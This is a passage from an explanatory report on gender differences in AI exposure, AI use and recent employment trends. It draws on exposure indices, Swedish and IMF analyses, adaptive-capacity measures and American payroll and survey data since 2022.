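If we take the midpoint of each band and assume that men and women are distributed the same way within the 40–60% band, average exposure is about 49% for women and about 47% for men. Women's average is higher because women are more common in the 60–70% band and men in the 30–40% band. Sondergeld and colleagues acknowledge that women tend to work in occupations with higher scores, but they conclude from the pattern across occupations that there is no clear link with sex. A chart with one dot per occupation can look flat even when the average woman's job scores higher than the average man's, because some occupations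 employ far more workers than others.

American data from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, show the difference between men and women at the opposite end of the exposure scale from the ILO's data. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) divided workers into fifths by exposure. Women and men are nearly equal in number in the most exposed fifth, but 70% of the least exposed fifth are men. Since women are about 47% of American workers, roughly a quarter of men and an eighth of women are in the least exposed fifth, so the size of the gap depends on which fifth a study counts.

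The ILO's top category is much smaller than a fifth of workers and consists mostly of clerical jobs. EIG's top fifth is large enough to include many well-paid professions, where men hold plenty of the jobs. This is probably the main reason the ILO finds a gap at the top and EIG doesn't.

### Other kinds of AI and automation

Whether men or women are more exposed can depend on which technology the scores cover. In *AI and Women's Employment in Europe*, Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025) compared an early version of the measure by Felten and colleagues with Webb's patent-based measure, using the same workers in 16 European countries. They ranked combinations of occupation and sector by exposure, divided them into tenths, and calculated women's share of employment in each tenth.

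On Webb's measure, women hold about three-quarters of the jobs in the least exposed tenth and only a quarter in the most exposed tenth. The pattern is less regular on the Felten measure, where women hold about a fifth of the jobs in the fourth tenth from the bottom, a little over half in the eighth and under 40% in the most exposed. So AI is a threat, or an opportunity, mainly for men on Webb's measure, while women are more exposed than men on the Felten measure.

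The breadth of an index's definition of AI can't fully explain why some indices rate men's work as more exposed, and others, particularly those focused on language models, women's. Felten and colleagues' scores barely changed when they narrowed their measure to language models. Webb's measure probably rates men's work as more exposed because its patents cover robots and scientific instruments more than chatbots, and men tend to hold the jobs that use such equipment.

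Albanesi and colleagues also looked at employment between 2011 and 2019, before ChatGPT. On both measures, women's share of employment rose more in the more exposed occupations. A ten-percentile increase in exposure went with a 2.2% rise in women's share on Webb's measure and a 2.9% rise on the other. These are associations, which the researchers connect with women's rising education. They show that a high exposure score in that decade did not mean women were about to lose ground.

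Men's jobs score much higher than women's for exposure to physical robots. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, occupations with the fewest women score 1.11 standard deviations above the average for robotics, and those with the most women score 0.48 below it. The correlation between robotics exposure and the share of women is −0.55. If robots with good AI become cheap enough to use on building sites and in warehouses, the most exposed jobs could belong mostly to men.

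Liu et al. (2025) found that past technological change consistently raised demand for occupations whose workers were better educated, better paid and more often women. Their model predicts that AI will do the reverse, shifting demand towards jobs that need less education, pay less and employ more men. Exposure scores do not forecast demand for labour, as this model does under certain assumptions, but both suggest that generative AI most affects the kinds of work that earlier technologies favoured.

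### Differences between countries

Whether women's or men's work is rated as more exposed also depends on the jobs women do in each country. Murugan and colleagues' calculations with the ILO's scores put women's average exposure in the Philippines at 0.296, a third higher than men's 0.221. In Jamaica, the average is 0.317 for women and 0.228 for men. Women in both countries often work in clerical, professional, service and sales jobs. In India, women average 0.200 and men 0.224, and in Pakistan, women average 0.197 and men 0.234. More women in India and Pakistan work on farms or in household businesses, where generative AI can do little to help.

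Across countries, the difference between women's and men's shares of white-collar employment explains 50.3% of the variation in the exposure gap, and adding sales jobs raises the figure to 87.8%. This is partly built in, because Murugan and colleagues gave each occupation the same score in every country, so only the mix of jobs could produce differences. The result is useful mainly because it shows which jobs account for the variation. Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025), in *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, also found a higher share of women than men in exposed occupations in most of the six economies they studied, which ranged from poorer to richer.

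In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) dropped the assumption that a job is equally exposed everywhere. They had a language model classify 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies, taking into account local conditions such as infrastructure. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the task and country combinations were exposed according to the American labels but not the local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Clerical occupations were exposed even in poor countries, however, so using local labels changes the comparison between women and men less than it changes the overall level of exposure.

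The atlas covers every kind of automation, and its researchers separated tasks where technology would replace workers from those where it would help them. They found that women's occupations were more exposed to replacement than men's across the 88 countries with suitable employment data. Where women work accounts for most of the difference, and variation in the scores between countries slightly reduces it. When the researchers instead grouped workers by industry in 72 countries, women were again more exposed overall, but men were more exposed in high-income countries.

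Garg and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to one cause, but one would expect it in countries where factories use many machines. Automation of physical work accounts for about 5% of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about 25% in high-income ones. An industry average gives every employee of a car plant the same score, including the women in its accounts office, and most of the plant's employees are men. Studies based on industries and studies based on occupations can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same country.

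### Where the gap comes from: Sweden

Average gaps don't explain why women hold more exposed jobs. Women might be more likely to have gone to university, or to work for local government. In *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, a discussion paper from the research institute RF Berlin, Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with Swedish records covering 2.5 million workers in 2021. They used Felten and colleagues' scores for language models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and matched them to 365 Swedish occupations.

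Women's average exposure was 0.548 and men's was 0.448, a gap equal to a tenth of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Women made up about 20% of workers in the least exposed occupations and over 60% in the most exposed.

The researchers described the gap as 22% of men's exposure, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every score would leave the gap at 0.100 but cut the percentage to about 11%. For the same reason, the Swedish 22% can't safely be compared with the 13.7% that Murugan and colleagues found on the ILO's scale.

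Gardberg and colleagues then fitted this equation:

exposure of a worker's occupation = α + β × (1 if the worker is a woman, 0 if a man) + controls + error

Without controls, β is the difference between the two averages. Adding a control restricts the comparison to workers who are alike in that respect. A control for education, for instance, compares university-educated women with university-educated men. If β then shrinks, some of the original gap came from men and women having different levels of education.

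| Workers compared | Gap between women and men, points |
|---|---|
| All workers | 10 |
| With the same education | Just under 7 |
| Also with similar experience, tenure and immigrant status, in the same region | Almost unchanged |
| Also in the same industry and sector (public or private) | About 5 |
| Also in the same firm | 3.7 |

Differences in education, public-sector employment, industry and employer account for a little over 60% of the gap. Among the women, 38% had at least two years of university, compared with 25% of the men, and more educated workers tend to have more exposed jobs. The public sector employed 45% of the women and 16% of the men.

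The remaining 3.7 points are a gap between women and men with similar education and experience in the same firm. Such a gap could arise if a typical firm's accounts, personnel and reception staff were mostly women and its technicians and drivers were mostly men. The equation can't show whether women chose those jobs or managers steered them there.

The 10-point gap is the relevant figure for how differently AI might affect women and men in Sweden, since a woman who works for a local council is exposed whatever her reason for working there. The 3.7-point gap suggests that if men and women had the same qualifications and were spread evenly across employers, the difference in exposure would shrink by more than half but wouldn't disappear.

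Swedish women earned 8.7% less than men in 2021, after adjusting for hours worked. Among men and women in equally exposed occupations, the gap was 15.4%. The overall gap was smaller because women were more likely than men to work in exposed occupations, which paid more on average. If AI raises or lowers pay in these occupations, it will therefore affect women in Sweden more than men.

None of these comparisons can show differences within an occupation, because every worker in it has the same score. The OECD gives the example of a woman in an entry-level science job at a factory and a more experienced male colleague. If she mostly prepares data and he mostly decides what to do with the results, AI could do much more of her job than his, but both would have the same exposure score.

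## Which exposed workers AI replaces and which it helps

Whether AI helps or hurts exposed workers depends partly on whether their jobs still need a person, whether they use AI, and how well they could cope if their jobs disappeared. Researchers have measured differences between men and women on all three.

### Jobs that still need a person

Economists at the IMF tried to separate the exposed jobs that AI is likely to support from those it is likely to replace. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, started from Felten and colleagues' 2021 ability-based scores. They then lowered the score of each occupation according to how likely a human was to stay in charge of the work. They called this likelihood potential complementarity, or θ:

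adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31, so their score doesn't change. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78, and their score falls by 47%. A higher adjusted score means a greater risk of replacement.

θ is the average of six components, each scored from 0 to 100, divided by 100. Five of them combine 11 O\*NET entries on working conditions, and the sixth is the education and training an occupation requires. In the table, the component scores for a university assistant and a primary school teacher are illustrative, and both jobs start with an exposure of 5.

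| Component | What it covers | Assistant | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | 60 | 90 |
| Responsibility | For other people's results, and for their health and safety | 35 | 62 |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors, closeness to other people | 30 | 45 |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions | 48 | 60 |
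| Routine | Little automation so far, unstructured work | 45 | 65 |
| Skills | Education, training and experience required | 40 | 80 |
| θ | | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted exposure | | 4.4 | 3.2 |

AI may be able to draft a teacher's lesson plans as easily as an assistant's letters, but somebody still has to teach the children in person. The case for a high θ is even clearer for nurses, who work close to patients and are responsible for their health. A hospital could use AI to write up nurses' notes, but it would still need nurses to care for patients. Pizzinelli and colleagues name critical care nurses among the workers who score high on criticality.

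Clerical workers have high exposure and low complementarity, and after the adjustment they have the highest scores of any broad occupational group. Managers have the highest complementarity, followed by professionals. Clerical and professional jobs both employ a larger share of women than of men, so women are overrepresented in both the high-risk and high-benefit groups.

In the IMF study, 68% of American women and 51% of American men worked in occupations with above-median exposure. In Brazil, 52% of women and 32% of men did. Men were more exposed only in India, at 28% to women's 24%. Men held more of the managerial jobs, but there were far fewer managerial jobs than professional ones.

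The benefits of AI differ more by education than the risks do. In the UK, 36% of graduates and 26% of the least educated workers were in high-risk occupations, which have high exposure and low complementarity. More than 50% of graduates and 17% of the least educated were in high-benefit occupations, which have high exposure and high complementarity. So a woman with a degree is much more likely to be in a high-benefit occupation than a woman without one, while their chances of being in a high-risk occupation are closer.

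θ depends a good deal on judgement. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O\*NET's 57 working conditions because they thought these mattered most, though leaving out any one component made little difference to the results. They also expected complementarity to matter less as AI improved and people came to trust it, so they added a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (θ − 0.31))

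With w at 1, the assistant scores 4.4 and the teacher 3.2, as before. With w at 0.5, they score 4.7 and 4.1, and with w at 0, both score 5. As w falls, the teacher loses more protection than the assistant, who had little to begin with. With a lower w, women in professional jobs would have more reason to worry than the 2023 results suggest.

θ also measures whether the work needs a person, not how many people it needs. A school usually needs a teacher for each class whether or not software marks the homework, so the number of teachers depends mainly on the number of classes. Hospitals often staff wards in a similar way. An office has no fixed ratio of assistants to letters, so time saved there can more easily become a job cut. Complementarity doesn't protect every worker in an occupation either, since those who can't use the software may lose out to colleagues who can.

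### Who uses AI at work

Women's jobs score higher on most indices of exposure to generative AI, but in Europe in 2024 women used AI at work less than men did. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed Eurofound survey interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. The survey asked whether they used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", with ChatGPT among the examples. Among men, 13.8% said yes, compared with 9.7% of women.

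Henseke then compared men and women who were increasingly alike:

| Workers compared | Gap between men and women, points |
|---|---|
| All workers | 4.1 |
| Same country, age group and migrant status | 4.3 |
| Also similar education and seniority | 5.6 |
| Also the same occupational group, with similar tasks and computer use | 4.4 |
| Also similar industry, workplace size and type of employment | 4.0 |

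The gap widens in the third row because more educated people tend to use AI more, and women's education should have put them ahead of men. Differences between men's and women's jobs explain little of the gap, since it is almost the same size at the bottom of the table as at the top. But the occupational groups are broad (one contains both lawyers and social workers), so some of the remaining gap may still come from men and women doing different jobs.

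Men and women in the least exposed fifth of jobs used AI at about the same rate. In the most exposed fifth, where AI could do the most, men were 7.5 points more likely to use it than women in the same occupational group. The estimated gaps for the fifths in between ranged from about 2 to 4 points and were imprecise.

Danish research that Henseke cites found a larger gap. Across 11 exposed occupations, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and a gap remained between men and women in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks. Among workers who didn't use it, women were more likely to say they needed training, while men were more likely to say their employer restricted it.

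Besides training, worry about AI may help explain the gap between men's and women's use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analyzes a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. Among younger, digitally skilled people with strong concerns, it exceeded 45 percentage points.

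The 45-point figure needs caution because dividing the sample by sex, age, skill and opinion leaves small groups. The survey also questioned different people each year, so Stephany and Duszynski matched similar respondents across the two years. They found that greater optimism about AI went with larger increases in use, especially among women. That fits their argument that worry discourages women from using AI, but it could also mean that people who try AI and find it useful become less worried about it.

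Women may also have less to gain from being seen to use AI, as the British experiment with identical CVs suggested. *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* (Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins, 2026), a brief from an American advocacy group, describes a similar result for computer code. When people believed a programmer had used AI, they thought the programmer less competent, and the drop was more than twice as large for women as for men. Where colleagues judge AI use this way, it may be sensible for a woman to avoid it.

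### Is the gap closing?

In the United States, women are now almost as likely as men to have ever used AI. Park (2026), in *The Gender Gap in AI*, reports that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. eMarketer's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* reports that use has risen by 11 percentage points among men and 19 among women since 2024, although it wrongly describes the figures as daily use. The gap has therefore shrunk from about 11 points to 3.

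Men still use chatbots more often and use a wider range of them. In Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini*, 44% of both men and women had used ChatGPT, but more men than women had used Copilot (22% to 13%) and Gemini (29% to 20%). Copilot is part of Microsoft's office software, so the difference could reflect who gets AI tools at work, but this is only a guess because the survey didn't limit the question to work.

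*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, compares survey answers with records of desktop browsing. In its survey of more than 5,000 American adults, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no statistically significant difference. Some of the gap in surveys, including the European one, may therefore come from how men and women describe their use. But men who used AI spent 4.6% of their browsing time on it, compared with 2.9% for women who used it. Desktop records also leave out AI use on phones and AI built into other software.

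Working women in the Shorenstein survey were less likely than men to report AI training, mentoring or encouragement from their employer. Both men and women who had this support used AI more. Employers could provide more support more easily than they could change women's views about mental health or the environment, although some of the link may arise because employers support staff who were already keen to use AI.

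Henseke cites cross-country research that found much smaller differences between men's and women's use of AI at work by late 2025. The European gap of 4.1 points may therefore have arisen because women started using AI later, and the figure is already old for a technology that has spread so fast.

### What a gap in use could do to pay and jobs

Experiments have found that generative AI makes some workers more productive, and Stephany and Duszynski cite studies linking AI skills to better pay and job prospects. If men use AI more, their pay could rise faster than women's, but the effect of the 2024 gap in use would be modest. If using AI raised a worker's pay by 10%, a gap of 4.1 percentage points in use would raise men's average pay by about 0.4% relative to women's, and the 7.5-point gap in the most exposed jobs would raise it by about 0.75%. Differences in how much people use AI and promotions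 that go to early users could add to this effect.

Even the 10% may be too high for now. Henseke describes Danish research in which AI changed how people worked but had no visible effect on their earnings or hours. Workers with AI skills also tend to be younger and better educated, so they might have earned more even without those skills.

The gap in AI use between men and women matters less for job security in the most female occupations. If the university department from the earlier example cuts its assistants from ten to eight, the head may keep the eight who use the software best. But about nine in ten American secretaries are women, so women would lose most of the secretarial jobs cut, whoever managers kept. Men's greater use of AI could do more to protect them in mixed occupations such as accounting and marketing, where managers choose between men and women.

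Using AI also does little to protect workers from being replaced by it. An employer that buys software to process expense forms can stop paying people to process them, however skilled they are with chatbots. Using AI helps workers most in jobs where the employer still wants a person to do the work.

### Getting through a job loss

Two workers who lose the same job can fare very differently. Sam Manning, who also worked on the 2023 task ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, and Tomás Aguirre measured how well workers in each American occupation could cope. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, define adaptive capacity as the ability to move to a new job at the least cost after losing one. Their index covers 356 occupations, with 95.9% of the workforce, and has four ingredients:

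- Savings, measured as median wealth excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts.
- Transferable skills, measured by how closely an occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations. Large and growing occupations count for more.
- Local jobs, measured by the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation live.
- Age, measured by the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

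The researchers put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weight, and rank the results from 0 to 100%. A score of 75% means that an occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers. They then compare these scores with exposure, measured by the β scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

| Occupation | Exposure, % | Adaptive capacity, % | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
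| Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical and executive | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

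Exposed workers are on average better able to adapt than others, in large part because of their savings. The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, while 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter.

Women make up about 86% of those 6.1 million, according to the version of *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* published by the think tank Brookings (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). That is about 5.2 million women and 0.9 million men, or roughly 7% of working women and 1% of working men, based on 2025 employment figures. The first three occupations in the table account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million.

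The total is sensitive to the choice of cut-off. General office clerks and medical secretaries sit just below the 25% cut-off, and receptionists just above it. Another version of Manning and Aguirre's study, which covers 300 occupations, counts only 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity. Moving general office clerks across the cut-off would alone produce most of that difference. Both versions find these workers concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs, so the finding that most are women is probably more reliable than the total.

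An occupation's average also hides large differences between its workers. A 30-year-old clerk in Chicago and a 60-year-old clerk in a small town get the same score. None of the four ingredients covers a partner's earnings or the care of children and parents, which can determine whether someone is able to wait for a good job or travel to a distant one.

### Hardship is different from job loss

Adaptive capacity describes what happens after a job loss, so a low score is no evidence that the loss will happen. Manning and Aguirre accept this, and write that neither their index nor exposure scores can predict who will lose work. The expected cost to a group of workers depends on both:

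expected cost per worker = chance of losing the job × cost of losing it

Suppose 5 in 100 secretaries lose their jobs and each of those 5 loses $40,000 in earnings over the following years, while 20 in 100 financial analysts lose their jobs and each of those 20 loses $15,000. Averaged over all workers in each occupation, the loss is $3,000 per analyst and $2,000 per secretary, even though an analyst who loses a job loses less than a secretary who does.

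The 6.1 million workers include all 831,000 medical secretaries, even though theirs is the secretarial occupation that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow. The figure should therefore not be read as a forecast of job losses.

A high share of older workers lowers an occupation's score because they find it harder to get another job. But an employer can also shrink an older workforce just by not replacing people who retire. That leaves fewer openings for younger people looking for their first office job, whom the index doesn't include because they were never in the occupation.

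Low adaptive capacity and actual job losses may still go together. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, attributes the difference largely to workers without a bachelor's degree. These workers probably have lower savings on average, but that alone doesn't show that low adaptive capacity caused the difference.

The index has better support as a guide to hardship, though the evidence is stronger for some of its components than for others. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that American workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find a new job than those aged 35 to 44. In another study, a 10-point rise in the transferability of skills went with earnings losses that were 1% to 4% smaller. Savings help people pay their bills while they search, but most studies find that they do little to raise pay in the next job. Education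 also protects workers less than one might expect. In one study, graduates' wages fell by 20% after a job loss, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school.

Professionals may therefore cope partly because they can absorb a larger drop in income and have more savings. Some workers can also move to safer jobs before they lose their current ones. Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, found that graduates in Brazil and the UK often moved from exposed jobs with low complementarity to exposed jobs with high complementarity. Clerks without degrees may find that move much harder.

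Most of the evidence behind the index comes from isolated job losses, where one employer cuts staff and similar jobs elsewhere survive, but AI could affect many clerical occupations at once. A secretary's skills transfer most easily to work such as reception, records and payroll. Much of that work is also exposed, so the index may understate how hard it would be for a secretary to find another job. Manning and Aguirre raise the possibility that displaced clerical workers would move into childcare, which has little exposure to AI. If many did, they would compete for jobs with current childcare workers, who are mostly women.

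## What has happened to men's and women's employment since 2022

Employment in the American jobs most exposed to AI has grown for both men and women since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but more slowly for women. Employers have also hired fewer people in their early twenties for these jobs. Economists still disagree about how much AI contributed to the slower growth in women's employment and to the drop in hiring.

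### Women's slower growth in exposed jobs

In October 2026 Pew Research Center published a comparison by Smith of men's and women's employment in 480 American occupations. It used monthly household surveys to compare 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026. Each occupation has a score from 0 to 3.5 for how far generative AI could do or help with its important tasks. Construction labourers score 0.70, carpenters 0.80, bank tellers 1.64 and software developers 3.10, according to a local news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

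Men's employment grew by 6.3% for each extra point of exposure, and women's by 0.2%. In occupations with an exposure score of 0, men's employment fell by 4.9%, and in those scoring 3.5 it rose by 17.8%. Women's employment hardly changed at either score (−0.1% and +0.5%). On these figures, women's employment did better than men's only in occupations scoring below about 0.8.

The results differ a great deal by education:

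| Education | Men, change per point of exposure, % | Women, change per point of exposure, % |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8 | −9.5 |
| Some college, including two-year degrees | +3.6 | −6.0 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Everyone | +6.3 | +0.2 |

The gains for men without degrees involve few people. Most of these men work in jobs less exposed to AI, such as driving trucks, moving freight or construction, while women without degrees are more often secretaries, receptionists or customer service representatives. In a hypothetical occupation with 10,000 men and 90,000 women, none of them graduates, an 8.8% rise in men's employment and a 9.5% fall in women's would mean 880 more men and 8,550 fewer women.

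AI exposure alone can't explain why men gained and women lost, because the analysis compares men and women in the same occupation, where both have the same exposure score. Men and women may do different tasks under the same job title or work for different kinds of employer. The number of women with degrees has also grown, and employers may have replaced some retiring secretaries with graduates. That would reduce the employment of less educated women even if AI had no effect.

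The dates are a bigger problem, because about 70% of the time between the midpoints of the two periods, July 2018 and October 2024, had passed before ChatGPT was released. The pandemic, the spread of remote work and early retirements also came between those dates. Adkins (2026) acknowledges in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that the analysis doesn't establish a cause, though the headline suggests one.

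Arshad (2026) reports in *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* that women have accounted for nearly all recent American job growth, so women's employment as a whole is not falling. The title probably refers to payroll jobs, which exclude the self-employed, since household surveys still show more men than women at work.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records give a better idea of when employment changed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and divides occupations into fifths by their β scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

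The three Stanford economists found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. To keep pace, it would have had to reach 110% of its 2022 level in the exposed jobs, but it stood at 89%:

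shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 was 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers have no comparable gap. The younger workers held only 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. Their shortfall therefore amounts to a little under 1% of all jobs in the sample, so it barely affects the totals.

Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and in occupations highly exposed to AI the drop was at least as large as elsewhere. Many firms seem not to have replaced workers who left.

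The study also tested whether the decline was larger where AI substitutes for workers, using Anthropic's records of which tasks people hand over to Claude (automation) and which they do with its help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation. Using Claude for help was not clearly linked to young people's employment, and it was linked to slightly faster employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

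Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously hurt young people most in the occupations where users delegate whole tasks to a chatbot. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, where it was about 19% for young people in the most exposed fifth. Still, the researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

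The weakness may be spreading. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly ADP bulletin, that employment of workers of all ages in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July, according to ADP Research, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 was down 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed. These are small changes in a sample of firms.

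### Young women and young men

The payroll study found steeper average declines for young women than for young men. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study each month, gives the figures for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Workers aged 22–25 | Women, % | Men, % |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most exposed fifth of occupations, November 2022 | 43.8 | 32.4 |
| Share in the second most exposed fifth | 21.2 | 18.1 |
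| Yearly change in employment since November 2022, most exposed fifth | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Yearly change since November 2022, least exposed fifth | +1.3 | +2.7 |
| Change in the past year, most exposed fifth | −5.4 | −3.1 |
| Change in the past year, least exposed fifth | −3.6 | +1.1 |

Young women are more likely than young men to work in the AI-exposed jobs that are shrinking, and their employment has grown more slowly at every level of exposure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, attributes most of the gap in employment growth to the different jobs women and men hold, but the published figures suggest that this explains only about a third of it.

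The two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for 65.0% of young women's jobs and 50.5% of young men's, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. Employment fell 11% in those occupations and grew 10% in the others, a gap of 21 points. If young women and men differed only in their mix of jobs, women's employment growth would have been about 3 points lower than men's by June 2026 (0.145 × 21).

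Women's slower growth within each group widens the gap further. By June 2026, the yearly rates in the table leave women's employment about 5 points behind men's in the least exposed fifth and about 6.5 points behind in the most exposed fifth. If the other fifths lie in between, young women's employment growth was 8 to 9.5 points below young men's overall, including 3 points from job mix.

AI could account for the 3 points and perhaps for the slightly wider gap in the most exposed jobs. It doesn't explain well why women's employment grew more slowly in the least exposed fifth, where many women work as cleaners or home health aides. In the past year, the gap between men and women was wider there (4.7 points) than in the most exposed fifth (2.3 points), although the least exposed fifth is small and its figures may be erratic. The researchers told Lichtenberg that the gaps between men and women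 were "not noticeably correlated with AI exposure".

Even the 3-point gap may be too large for the country as a whole, because the ADP sample has an unusually high share of exposed jobs, especially among women. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that in the government's monthly household survey, 37.8% of young women and 31.4% of young men worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. With that mix, the same growth rates would produce a gap of about 1.3 points.

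These results are hard to reconcile with Smith's, in which the gap between men and women widened steeply as exposure rose. One reason may be that the household surveys cover workers of all ages and changes since 2017–19, while the payroll figures cover people aged 22 to 25 since late 2022. Education may also matter. The payroll study found that in occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs did worse than the least exposed for workers up to age 30, not just 25. This fits the losses among women without degrees in the household surveys, but not the gains among men.

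### Which entry-level jobs are shrinking

Software development and customer service are among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen most clearly. Most software developers are men, so a slump in junior coding jobs would hurt mostly young men. Customer service is the largest highly exposed occupation among women in the ADP sample and the second largest among men, so fewer call-centre openings would hurt both sexes, probably women more.

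Software accounts for little of the overall decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations went from 19.3 points to 19.0. Besides customer service, the largest highly exposed occupations among women include accountants and human resources specialists. Chief executives rank second on the list for women and first for men, which is implausible and suggests that ADP matches job titles to occupations only roughly.

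Some jobs that employ many young women are growing. Employment of home health aides, for example, has risen faster among the youngest workers than among older ones. But men are taking most of the jobs that AI creates. Adkins cites LinkedIn research in which women made up 26% of American hires into AI occupations in 2025.

### Education, earlier trends and other data

The payroll results weaken when the researchers account for education. In their main sample, young people's employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. In a second sample, which includes firms with shorter records, the same comparison reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

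Whether that undermines the case against AI depends on why education matters. If the pandemic damaged students' schooling, employers may want fewer recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, so an occupation's share of graduates may partly measure its exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Young American women are more likely than young men to have degrees, so a general slump in graduate hiring would also affect them more.

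The exposed jobs were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022 it was roughly back at its 2018–19 level. The end of a pandemic boom could explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17.

Official surveys show a much smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the ADP sample, it grew 13 points less. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but differ for education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the most exposed jobs did better than the least exposed in the official survey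 and worse in ADP's records.

That disagreement matters especially for women, because they hold most jobs in health and education. If the official survey is right, the payroll study exaggerates young women's losses. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its 2024 survey. Counting respondents without weights widens the survey's overall gap from 2 points to about 5, still well short of the payroll study's 13.

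### The long decline of clerical work

Employers were cutting clerical jobs well before 2022, as word processors, spreadsheets and online forms reduced the number of people an office needed. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) links changes in American jobs since 1968 to technological change, the collapse of manufacturing and the growth of services.

A slow decline that began before ChatGPT could produce much of the household survey result. Suppose secretarial employment among women without degrees had fallen by 1.6% a year since 2018, both before and after ChatGPT's release. By October 2024, after six and a quarter years of decline, it would be almost 10% lower, close to the 9.5% fall per point of exposure among women with a high school education or less. The 1.6% is illustrative, but comparing two periods can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden one that began in 2023.

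The payroll study is a better test of whether a steady decline in clerical work explains the gap among young workers, because its records are monthly. If the decline explained the gap, young workers' employment in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, should already have been lower in 2022 than in 2018–19. It was about the same, although the pandemic's boom in office hiring might have hidden a decline. The decline in clerical work also cannot explain why there are fewer young software developers.

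Workers over 50 show no similar gap, but this is less useful for identifying the cause. A long, gradual decline would also appear first among the young if employers cut jobs by not replacing people who left. The long decline of clerical work probably explains a good part of what has happened to the employment of women without degrees, but less of the fall in young people's employment since 2022.

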